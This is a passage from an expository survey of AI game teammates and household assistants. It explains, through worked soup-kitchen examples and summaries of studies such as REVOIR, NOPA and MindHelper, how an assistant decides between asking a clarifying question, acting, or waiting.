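The response times are almost the same, so a player would hardly notice which version was running. Dividing the work mainly saves money, because the same computers can handle more than four times as many orders as with the larger components alone. In a separate test of how well the system interpreted orders, it passed only 402 of the 2,550 to the larger language model.

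The assistant's makers took all these measurements. Players rated each response thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and annotators corrected the failures to produce the correct answers for the test. A response that a player liked apparently became the correct answer, which may favour the system that produced it. The accuracy figure measures only whether the assistant carried out the order, which may differ from what the player wanted.

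In Tencent's small user study, 24 players compared F.A.C.U.L. with random human teammates, a teammate controlled from a menu, and playing alone. They favoured F.A.C.U.L. for carrying out orders, interaction and efficient teamwork, and rated it about as highly as human teammates for enjoyment. But the researchers chose people who played often and had already used F.A.C.U.L., so the participants may have liked it more than other players would.

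There is less evidence about PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that the South Korean company Krafton developed with NVIDIA for the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. GamesMEA's *KRAFTON unveils PUBG Ally Duo beta with AI teammate* describes a mode in which a player teams up with an AI character called Ella and talks to her about movement, items and strategy. The beta test was due to run from 17 June to 1 July 2026, according to Krafton's announcement, which 蕃新聞 reprinted in Chinese as *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026).

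Ella runs on a small language model on the player's own computer. According to Krafton's announcement, Ella responds quickly when moving and looting, and bases strategic decisions on the wider situation and the conversation. NVIDIA says Ella can loot, fight and navigate without constant instructions. Krafton calls the delay "extremely low" but gives no figure. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that, to train the system, Krafton rented internet cafés and collected data from tens of thousands of matches with real players.

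After the beta, Krafton's head of AI research for games said that players dislike bots that are too good. He said the goal was a humanlike partner that people would want to play with, and the next step was a model that combines vision and speech. His remarks appear in a Korean news report, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표* (곽, 2026), which gives no results from the beta.

The AI and Games Conference programme lists *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), a Krafton talk scheduled for 10 November, as covering lessons from testing with real players and from live deployment. The entry contains no figures. Krafton's public descriptions cover what Ella should be able to do, but not how often she understands an order or how long she takes to respond.

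## Choosing between asking and acting

After the chopped lettuce and the request for a tomato, the assistant in the example kitchen gives Bob Soup a probability of 0.79, Cathy Soup 0.17 and Alice Soup 0.04. It could ask which soup its partner wants, but the answer is unlikely to change its next action, since chopping a tomato is right with probability 0.96. Chopping a tomato would also be right for David Soup, which isn't on the assistant's list.

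The agent can wait to ask which soup its partner wants until the soups call for different actions, which happens when either lettuce or onion has to go into the pot with the tomato. By then the partner may have shown their choice by picking up an onion.

Starting with shared steps is safe only if they leave the other goals within reach. Chopping a tomato unnecessarily wastes only a tomato and a few seconds, but using up a key in Doors, Keys and Gems can put a gem out of reach.

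*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is unsure what its user wants. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email for signs of a meeting. If LookOut found a date and time, it filled in an appointment. If it could tell only which week the message meant, it opened the calendar at that week and left the rest to the user.

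### How sure the assistant has to be

Once the shared steps run out, the assistant has to commit to a soup or ask. Suppose the right soup earns 20 points, the wrong one loses 10, and a question costs $c$ points in time and attention. If the most likely soup has probability $p$, making it without asking earns on average

$$20p - 10(1 - p) = 30p - 10$$

If the partner always answers correctly, asking first earns $20 - c$. Acting is better when $30p - 10 > 20 - c$, which simplifies to

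$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{30}$$

With $c$ at 2, the threshold is 0.93. At a belief of 0.79, acting earns 13.7 points on average and asking earns 18, so the assistant should ask. It should act on the same belief only if $c$ were more than 6.3 points.

Horvitz used thresholds of this kind to decide when LookOut should step in. He started with the choice between acting and doing nothing, which has four possible outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user has the goal or doesn't. Writing $u(A, G)$ for the value of acting when the user has the goal, and $\neg$ for "not", the two options are equally good at

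$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)}{u(A, G) - u(\neg A, G) + u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)}$$

If doing nothing is worth 0 in the kitchen, $p^*$ is 10/30, or one third. An assistant that can't ask should therefore make Soup for Bob at a much lower probability that he wants it than an assistant that can ask.

Adding a question as a third option gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. Suppose the assistant offers to make Bob Soup and gives up if the partner declines. The offer is worth 18 points if the partner wants Bob Soup and −2 if not. The assistant should then do nothing if the probability that the partner wants Bob Soup is below 0.1, ask if it is between 0.1 and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8. The upper threshold is lower than 0.93 because a question is less useful when the assistant doesn't make another soup after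 a "no".

The thresholds also depend on the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when someone is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted interruption does more harm, and lower when they are in a hurry, because going without help does more harm. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves.

### When the partner can correct a mistake

So far, a wrong soup has been final. Suppose instead that the partner can stop the assistant and name the right soup, and that the wasted work and the correction together cost 8 points. A wrong guess then ends with the right soup and a score of 12, so acting at once earns

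$$20p + 12(1 - p) = 12 + 8p$$

At 0.79, acting gives 18.3 points, slightly more than the 18 for asking. The threshold for acting has fallen from 0.93 to $1 - c/8$, or 0.75. The assistant's belief hasn't changed, but it should now start on Bob Soup without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumes that the interaction ends as soon as the assistant acts. This overstates the value of questions when the user could simply object to the action. Their model covers both interactions that end when the assistant acts and interactions that the user decides when to end. In a game, both cases can occur within a minute. For example, the partner can take an onion off the chopping board, but nobody can take back a soup that has been served to a customer.

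Relying on corrections also requires a partner who notices mistakes. If the partner overlooks the wrong soup, it is served and the team loses the usual 10 points. With these numbers, acting first beats asking only if the partner catches more than 93 percent of the mistakes, which a busy cook may not do.

### Why some planners never ask

CLIPS minimises expected cost and never asks a question. It estimates the cost of an action by working out how an assistant that knew the goal would continue, then averaging over the possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this shortcut, known as the QMDP approximation, because planning with realistic uncertainty is much harder. The shortcut in effect assumes that the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards.

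On that assumption, asking a question adds nothing. Suppose waiting one step loses half a point. A QMDP planner in the kitchen would value waiting at 19.5 points, asking at 18 and making Bob Soup at 13.7. It would wait, because its calculation assumes the soup will be known one step later. If the partner then did nothing informative, the planner would repeat the calculation and wait again. CLIPS has no questions among its actions, but adding them wouldn't help as long as some other harmless action lost fewer points than asking.

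The approximation still handles shared steps well. It fails when the assistant needs to spend something now to make a better decision later.

### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is how much better the assistant's next decision is expected to be once a question has an answer. Let $U(\theta, a)$ be the score for action $a$ when the goal is $\theta$. With belief $b$, the best the assistant can expect from acting now is

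$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

Each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$ would change the belief to some $b_y$. The value of the question is the average of $V$ over the answers, minus what the assistant can already expect:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid b, q)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Asking which soup the partner wants is worth $20 - 13.7 = 6.3$ points, which is why asking was worthwhile only up to a penalty of 6.3 points. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model generates a few questions and plausible replies to each, uses the replies to estimate each question's value, and subtracts a penalty for asking. If the best result is positive, the model asks that question and repeats the process with its updated belief. Otherwise it acts. The procedure also sets a fixed limit on the number of questions.

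A more common approach is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most. A question's *information gain* is the expected reduction in entropy from its answer. Questions with high information gain often have high value, but not always. The table compares four questions the assistant could ask, at 2 points each.

| | Information gain | Expected score after the answer | Score minus the cost of asking |
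|---|---|---|---|
| Which soup do you want? | 0.62 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Do you want Bob Soup? | 0.51 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Do you want Cathy Soup? | 0.46 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Do you want Alice Soup? | 0.17 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| No question | – | 13.7 | 13.7 |

The questions about Bob Soup and Cathy Soup have different information gains but exactly the same value, because after either one the assistant makes a mistake only if the partner wants Alice Soup. Asking about Alice Soup would reduce the uncertainty, but the penalty for asking would outweigh the benefit.

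Suppose the partner is also equally likely to prefer a blue or a white bowl, and the choice of bowl doesn't affect the score. Asking about the bowl has an information gain of 0.69, more than any question in the table, but a value of zero. An assistant that asks until its uncertainty is low enough could waste its partner's time on questions that don't affect the score.

### How REVOIR decides

In the kitchen, the assistant can do these sums exactly because there are three soups with known scores. A request in ordinary language may have countless possible meanings and no score attached. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) to make the same comparison with a language model supplying the missing parts. In their question-answering test, it works like this at each turn:

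1. The language model reads the conversation and proposes five possible intentions. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each one fits what the user has said, and REVOIR rescales the ratings into probabilities.
2. The model proposes an action and rates how well it would satisfy each possible intention. The weighted average, minus the action's cost, is the immediate value of acting.
3. If the user can correct the assistant, the model writes the correction that a user with each intention would give. REVOIR updates the probabilities and adds the expected value of trying again.
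4. The model proposes five questions and writes the answer that a user with each intention would give. For every simulated answer, REVOIR updates the probabilities and works out how well it could then act.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if its value, after subtracting the cost of reading and answering it, is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it acts.

In symbols, the two values are

$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}\left[R(b') - C_{\text{correction}}\right]$$

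$$V_{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{act}}(b'')\right] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}$$

$R(b)$ is the immediate value of acting with belief $b$. The belief becomes $b'$ after a correction and $b''$ after an answer. If the assistant's action ends the interaction, the second term of $V_{\text{act}}$ disappears. Otherwise, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely intention, which would be 0.21 in the kitchen.

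The user sets a limit on how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty. Above it, the penalty rises with length, reaching 1, the highest possible reward for an answer, at twice the limit.

### What REVOIR achieved

One test used a simulated household with more than 230 objects, where the assistant had to prepare food for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before the meal. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59 percent of preferences for users in the examples and 56 percent for new users. An assistant trained in earlier work specifically to ask good questions in this household satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

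Some of this improvement came from the examples, which helped REVOIR guess preferences, rather than from its choice of when to ask. Without the examples, it satisfied 50 to 52 percent, about the same as always asking, but with one eleventh of the questions. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started work, while the other assistants could ask along the way.

The question-answering test shows what happens when users can make corrections. It uses questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has one answer for the 1947 film and another for the 1994 remake. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and a version of it that maximises information gain both had the highest word limits. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

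| | Questions, answer final | Score, answer final | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Information-gain version | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| No questions | 0 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

When users could correct it, REVOIR asked less than half as many questions and did just as well. The information-gain version kept asking because the chance of a later correction doesn't reduce its current uncertainty. With this model, the scores are so close that REVOIR's advantage is almost entirely in asking fewer questions. With the larger models Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it also gave better answers than ReAct.

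Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning at length didn't help models recognize when a question was worth asking. At reasoning settings above low, GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct asked very few questions, and its answers didn't steadily improve. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers think the models spent the extra effort on improving their answer to the question as they had understood it, without considering whether they had understood it correctly.

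### What REVOIR leaves out

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose there are four equally likely soups. The right soup earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 30, and each yes-or-no question deducts 2 points and rules out half the soups. After one question, two soups remain, and guessing between them would lose 5 points on average. An assistant that looks one question ahead therefore calculates no benefit from asking and does nothing. Asking two questions would identify the soup and earn 16 points after deductions.

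Language models played all the users in these tests. To check how realistic the simulated users in the question-answering test were, nine people read conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but when the simulated user rejected an answer, they agreed in only 8 of 18. Real users may therefore accept more answers than the simulation suggests, including some wrong ones, which would make acting first and waiting for corrections riskier.

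In one test, the simulated users gave uncooperative replies, such as "Just go with your best guess," to a fifth of the questions and failed answers. REVOIR's internal model of the user didn't allow for such replies, yet its results held up better than ReAct's as they became more frequent.

REVOIR's most serious gap for games is that it assumes the user leaves all the physical work to the assistant. It isn't designed for two players who both act, or for mixing questions freely with unfinished work. In a shared kitchen, the partner's next move may answer a question before the assistant asks it, but REVOIR can't count that as a reason to wait.

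### Asking with a limited supply of questions

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice between asking and acting in a cooperative version of Battleship. One player, the Captain, has up to 40 shots and 15 questions to sink ships hidden on an 8 by 8 board. The other, the Spotter, sees the ships but can only answer yes or no. Both players know the goal, so the game tests how well they gather and use information, not how well they infer intentions.

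The researchers gave language models a simple rule for each turn. The model proposes several questions, and a program picks the one with the highest information gain. It then compares the best available shot now with the best shot it could expect to have after the answer, and asks if

$$\gamma\, \hat{p}_{\text{after}} > p_{\text{now}}$$

where $p_{\text{now}}$ and $\hat{p}_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities of a hit and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If the best shot has a 40 percent chance of hitting and a question would raise this to 50 percent, the Captain asks. If the question would raise it only to 42 percent, the Captain shoots.

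The program also allows for wrong answers. If a Spotter gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, a question to which the true answer is "yes" with probability $p$ has an information gain of

$$H(\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)p) - H(\varepsilon)$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. The gain is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, even the best question yields 0.53 bits instead of a full bit.

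People make such errors too. In 126 games between 42 volunteers, the Spotters answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly. If the partner in the kitchen were equally reliable and the assistant simply followed the answer, asking would earn 15.75 points instead of 18, which is still more than the 13.7 for acting at once.

Using a program to choose questions for information gain, with no other help, raised the targeting scores of two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models didn't make good use of the answers. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help. Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 percent.

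The number of questions a player asks is a poor guide to how well they play. People and GPT-5 asked about 8 questions per game, while the weaker models used nearly all 15 they were allowed, often at the start. More than a sixth of Llama-4-Scout's questions could not have given it any new information. Yet human pairs who asked more questions tended to do better. People's questions were rarely redundant, and a question helps if it is informative and the player then acts on the answer.

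### Telling the assistant what a question costs

In Battleship, a question costs nothing until the supply runs out. Elsewhere, the cost depends on the person and the moment, so a fixed rule for asking will suit some partners badly. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant that receives the costs as part of its instructions. It answers ambiguous factual questions, and its reward is

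$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n - \beta\, w$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of clarifying questions, and $w$ is the number of words in the final answer. Asking is worthwhile if it would raise expected accuracy by more than $\alpha$.

The penalty for using words matters because the assistant can also handle ambiguity by acting on several interpretations at once. In the kitchen, it could make both Bob Soup and Cathy Soup and let the partner take the right one. This would earn an average of 18.8 points, minus the penalty for making the extra soup. It would beat asking only if that penalty were less than 0.8 points.

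During training, one language model played the user and another played the assistant, and the penalties varied between conversations. For each question and pair of penalties, the researchers found which sequence of actions had the highest average score across all interpretations of the question, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging keeps the assistant from learning to guess just because one guess was lucky.

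The table shows how often the trained assistant, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, asked a clarifying question about an ambiguous query. Two larger models received the costs in their instructions but no special training.

| | Question costs 0 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained assistant | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

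Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, but adjusted less than the trained assistant, which also responded sensibly to penalties it hadn't encountered in training. Telling a language model the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will take it into account. The trained assistant still needs someone to supply the right penalty, and the researchers leave open how to infer it from a user's behaviour.

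A measure of how well an assistant asks can also contain a price that nobody chose deliberately. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested household robots that helped simulated people over several days, with 12 opportunities to help each day. Before acting, the robot could ask about the person's general intention, the specific task, or both, within a limited budget. The researchers scored the robots by what they call clarification utility:

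$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

Under this formula, asking questions improves the score only if accuracy rises by a larger factor than the denominator. If a robot is right 70 percent of the time without asking, then asking at every fifth step must raise its accuracy above 84 percent to improve its score. A robot that asks at every step must more than double its accuracy, which is impossible if it was already right at least half the time. In the kitchen, asking was clearly better when counted in points, but under this formula always asking would score 0.50 even if every soup were correct, while always acting at a belief of 0.79 would score 0.79.

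He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure penalizes every question equally. Their results are more useful for comparing ways of deciding when to ask. Robots that could ask generally helped more accurately than those that couldn't, especially when the person or the home changed from day to day. A model given a few examples of when to ask was accurate but asked most often. Robots that learned from the results of earlier days reached similar accuracy with fewer questions, because they could ask while a person was unfamiliar and later rely on past interactions.

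### What talking costs in a shared kitchen

All these calculations depend on how much a question burdens a real partner, and the researchers mostly chose that number themselves. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence from 68 participants, who made burgers in a version of Overcooked with an assistant based on GPT-4o mini. Depending on the group, messages could go both ways, one way or not at all. Everyone played with two versions of the assistant, one of which had a module for inferring the person's habits and plans. The table gives the average of each participant's best scores.

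| Who could send messages | Without the inference module | With the inference module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Only the assistant | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

The pairs who couldn't talk did best, and those who could talk freely did worst. The gap was 13 to 16 points, roughly the value of one burger. Participants said sending messages added to their workload, and most of those who could send them averaged fewer than one per game. Most participants who could receive messages found them hard to follow while playing and watched what the assistant did instead. Some found the messages useful for avoiding work the assistant was already doing.

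This doesn't show that a well-chosen question would have hurt. The assistant used its messages mainly to announce its plans or state what the team needed, and the researchers didn't design them as clarifying questions. Both players could also see every order on the screen, so the person had no secret goal to reveal, and a message could usually settle no more than who would do what. With so little to learn, even a quick message might not have been worth sending.

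The number of points lost to communication also depends on how people send messages. These participants steered with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to click one of 11 prepared messages, while orders expired and beef burned. Speaking would have left their hands free, though they would still have had to listen. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, and scores within a group often varied by more than the difference between the best and worst groups. The study therefore supports assuming that communication loses points during fast play, but it can't show whether the loss is nearer to 2 points or to 6.

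## Helping without being asked, and when to wait

A question can take more of a busy partner's attention than it is worth. If the partner says nothing, the assistant can still learn from their next move, which they were going to make anyway. But waiting for that move takes time the assistant could have spent helping.

Suppose the partner in the example kitchen has chopped a lettuce and asked for nothing, so the assistant still gives onion and tomato each a probability of 0.55. Chopping a needed ingredient now would save the partner 10 seconds. Starting after the partner's next step would save 6. Chopping the wrong one would lose 8, because the partner would have to clear it away. If $p$ is the probability that the ingredient is needed, acting now saves on average

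$$10p - 8(1 - p) = 18p - 8$$

When $p$ is 0.55, this is 1.9 seconds. If the partner's next step will be towards either the onions or the tomatoes, waiting for it saves 6 seconds, so the assistant should wait. It should act at once only if $p$ is above 0.78.

Waiting is worthwhile here only because the partner's next step reveals the goal. If the next step were wiping the counter, the assistant would learn nothing more about the goal by waiting, and helping late would lose 0.3 seconds on average. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, recommends estimating both how large the uncertainty is and whether further interaction is likely to resolve it.

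### How NOPA finds a useful step

NOPA, which Puig and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system that could make this choice with hundreds of possible goals. In their Online Watch-And-Help challenge, there are 661 possible goals across five kinds of chore. NOPA works as follows:

1. A neural network compares the apartment's current state with its starting state and proposes 20 possible goals.
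2. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps.
3. When the person acts, NOPA rejects every goal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action. If no goals remain, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 new ones.
4. NOPA lists the subgoals that appear in the remaining goals and plans, such as a plate on the kitchen table or a plate in the person's hands.
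5. It picks the most valuable subgoal, takes one action towards it and starts again.

The third step is a rough form of inverse planning, in which a goal either survives or doesn't. The value of a subgoal $e$ in the fifth step, with the weights the researchers used, is

$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max(L^H - L^R, 0) - L^R - 5d$$

$p(e)$ is the share of the remaining guesses that include the subgoal. $L^H$ and $L^R$ are the numbers of steps the person and the assistant would need to reach it, and $d$ is how much further reaching the subgoal would take the apartment from its starting state.

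Suppose the person would need 30 steps to put a plate on the table, the assistant would need 8, and moving the plate counts as a change of 1. If 18 of the 20 guesses include the plate, the value is $0.9 \times 22 - 8 - 5 = 6.8$. If only 8 do, the value is −4.2. Leaving an object where it is has a value of zero, so the assistant fetches the plate only if at least 12 guesses include it.

The same formula can favour handing an object to the person. If the plates go on the kitchen table in half the guesses and on the coffee table in the other half, neither place has a probability above 0.5. But the person will carry the plates either way, so handing them over is useful. The last term gives the assistant a reason to put back an unneeded fork it has picked up.

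In one test, the person was setting the kitchen table for three. When they walked towards the dishwasher, NOPA ruled out goals involving food that wasn't in the dishwasher. The assistant stood still until the person picked up a fork at step 8, and it then went to get a plate. At step 10, the person walked to the kitchen table, which made clear where the plate should go.

Puig and colleagues measured speedup by dividing the time the person needed alone by the time they needed with help, then subtracting 1. An assistant given the goal reached 1.29, so the pair finished more than twice as fast as the person alone. NOPA did best among the assistants that had to infer the goal. It beat one that followed only the network's most likely guess, by a wider margin when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and guessed less accurately. It also beat an assistant that made no inference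 and chose the subgoal most common among randomly drawn goals. A planner controlled the person in these tests, but the assistants ranked in the same order in 40 further trials with ten human participants.

### What MindZero changed

MindZero, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, uses NOPA's planner in the household but replaces its goal inference with a language model trained without goal labels. In training, a larger language model rated each proposed goal on how well it explained the person's actions and how plausible it was. Without the plausibility rating, the smaller model could score well by proposing that the person wanted every object in the apartment, since that would explain almost anything they picked up. Removing the plausibility rating reduced the speedup from 19.1 to 17.0 percent.

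The table shows how much faster the simulated person finished with each model's help.

| Setting | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.4% | 23.0% |
| Gridworld | Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.1% | 24.5% |
| Household | Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% |
| Household | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| Household | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 4.3% |

Speedup compares rates, so a 19.1 percent speedup means about 16 percent less time. An assistant that pursued a random goal in the household slowed the person down by 2.2 percent. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training, achieved a 12.3 percent speedup but needed more than five times as much computation as the trained Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B improved little, probably because the researchers first had to teach it the answer format using another model's mediocre guesses.

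Much of the benefit came from inferring the goal early enough to help. In the gridworld, MindZero's guesses improved steadily throughout, while the untrained models' guesses became accurate only near the end, when there was little left to do. But this comparison favours MindZero, because only its instructions included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer block first. The researchers also used only 20 gridworld episodes.

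In the study with 12 people, the untrained Qwen3-4B made them only 2.6 percent faster, far less than the trained version did. MindZero's speedups can't be compared with NOPA's, because NOPA could see the whole apartment and MindZero's household assistant could not.

### When the person has to undo the help

An assistant's wrong guess can change what the person does next, so a recording of someone working alone is a poor test of unprompted help. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measured the difference. They define the robot's benefit by comparing what happens with the robot present to what would have happened without it:

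$$\text{net benefit} = \Delta V - \Delta C$$

$\Delta V$ is the change in the value of the goals the person completes, and $\Delta C$ is the change in the effort required. Fetching a bowl before the person needs it reduces effort, but putting it in the wrong cupboard adds effort because the person has to look for it.

Researchers tested robots that predict which household objects a person will need and move them in advance. On fixed recordings, two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a robot makes most of the needed moves and few wrong ones. When a language model played a person who could accept each move, reverse it or take the object elsewhere, the scores fell to 0.22 for SLaTe-PRO and 0.002 for STREAK.

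The next table shows how the robot affected the simulated person's work, as a percentage of the actions the person would have taken alone. Net actions saved are the actions the person could skip minus the extra ones they took to undo the robot's moves. Disrupted actions are those the person still took but had to change because of a wrong move.

| Robot | Net actions saved | Disrupted actions |
|---|---|---|
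| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Robot that knows the person's next moves | 44.4% | 8.2% |

STREAK added about 160 actions for every 100 the person would have taken alone. A wrong move put the home in a state unlike those in the robot's training data, which led to more wrong moves. Retraining every five days didn't solve this, because the new data included the effects of the robot's mistakes.

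GAP, Patel and Chernova's own method, infers the person's goals and also predicts single actions. It learns how far in advance each kind of help is useful, and briefly avoids repeating a move the person has just reversed. About a quarter of its moves prepared for goals the person hadn't started on. These were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for moves that helped with the current goal, so acting earlier did mean more mistakes. The size of the penalty is less certain, because a real person would probably have switched STREAK off long before it added so much work.

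### Staying silent until the person is stuck

A more cautious assistant can wait until the person clearly needs help. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots can do this in simulated homes. The robot should act only when a false belief or an unstated goal prevents someone from making progress.

In one example, a man named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot knows the apple is in the refrigerator, but it should say and do nothing while David is busy with something else. His mistake may never matter, in which case correcting it would only interrupt him. If he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it for him.

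The researchers measured how often each robot helped within the right period when someone needed help, and how often it stayed silent throughout when nobody did.

| | Helped at the right time | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| OneThinker | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
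| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

The high silence scores are misleading. OneThinker, a model designed for reasoning about video, never intervened, yet its first two scores average 50 percent, close to GPT-5.4's 55 percent. A benchmark for restraint therefore has to report missed opportunities separately, because otherwise a robot that does nothing can appear partly competent.

MindClaw, the researchers' own system, keeps one record of where objects are and another of where each person thinks they are. If the two differ, it checks whether the difference is blocking the person before it decides whether to act. Without these records, it completed no tasks and failed to start an action in 76 percent of cases that needed one. Even with them, it missed nearly two thirds of the moments when it should have helped.

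Waiting until a partner is stuck works better when the partner has a false belief than in ordinary teamwork. An assistant that always waited would never chop an onion in advance, even if it were almost certain that its partner needed one.

Systems with similar F1 scores can interrupt at very different rates. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tests systems that watch video and decide when to speak. The best system reached an F1 of 42 percent when its instructions specified what help to give. When it had only a general role, its F1 was just 1.5 percentage points higher than that of another system, LiveStar. But LiveStar spoke when no help was due 7.65 times a minute, or about once every eight seconds, while the best system did so 0.18 times a minute, or about once every five and a half minutes. Most people would find the two very different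 to work with.

### Moves that lead the partner to reveal the goal

An assistant can also make the partner's next move more informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. They call these critical decision points and measure the disagreement between goals by

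$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(P(\cdot \mid s, \theta_i),\, P(\cdot \mid s, \theta_j)\big)$$

where $P(\cdot \mid s, \theta_i)$ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions in state $s$ if their goal is $\theta_i$, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Suppose the partner in the kitchen wants either Alice Soup or Bob Soup and has chopped the lettuce, but the pot still needs water. With either goal, they would fill the pot next with probability 0.6 and otherwise take an onion for Alice Soup or a tomato for Bob Soup. Let $D$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each next move under the two goals, which is 0.4 here. If the assistant fills the pot first, the partner must take the onion or the tomato next, so $D$ rises to 1. Filling the pot helps with both soups and lets the assistant learn from the partner's next move which one they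 want.

The researchers' robot looks up to four moves ahead. It favours moves that fit many recipes and lead the person to make an informative move. In one example, the person is making either a salad or a stew, and the robot helps collect the shared ingredients but doesn't put them in a bowl or pan. The person then puts kale in the bowl for salad or the pan for stew, which reveals the dish.

The researchers tested the robot with simulated people making 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average. The robot caused 0.7 extra steps per recipe. A robot that chose moves mainly to gain information caused 7.0, and one that looked for critical decision points but ignored what had already happened caused 9.5. Bayesian Delegation, an earlier method that infers the likely goal and works towards it but doesn't try to make the person's next move revealing, caused 11.0.

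Both parts of the robot's rule mattered. When it considered only whether a move fitted many recipes, it predicted the dish well but took many unnecessary steps. When it considered only how much it would learn, it took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted the dish poorly.

These results may overstate the method's advantage in games where players can wait. The person and the robot took turns and neither could wait, so a robot that was unsure of the recipe had to act, and a wrong move counted as an extra step. The simulated people also never made mistakes or changed their minds. In a test on a physical robot, the method caused one extra step for the first dish and three for the second, compared with seven to ten for the other methods, but the human partner was one of the researchers.

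### Help on request or after a pause

An assistant that knows exactly what a person wants still has to decide when to step in. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) studied this using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way so that a red car can leave the board. The AI always knew the shortest solution from the current position, so the study could compare ways of timing help without wrong guesses complicating the comparison.

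The 66 participants formed three equal groups. One group had no help. Another could press a button for help and choose how many moves the AI would make. In the third, participants decided before each puzzle how long a pause would trigger help and how many moves the AI would then make. Everyone started each puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent per second, plus 5 cents for every move the AI made. Participants received their average remaining balance as a bonus.

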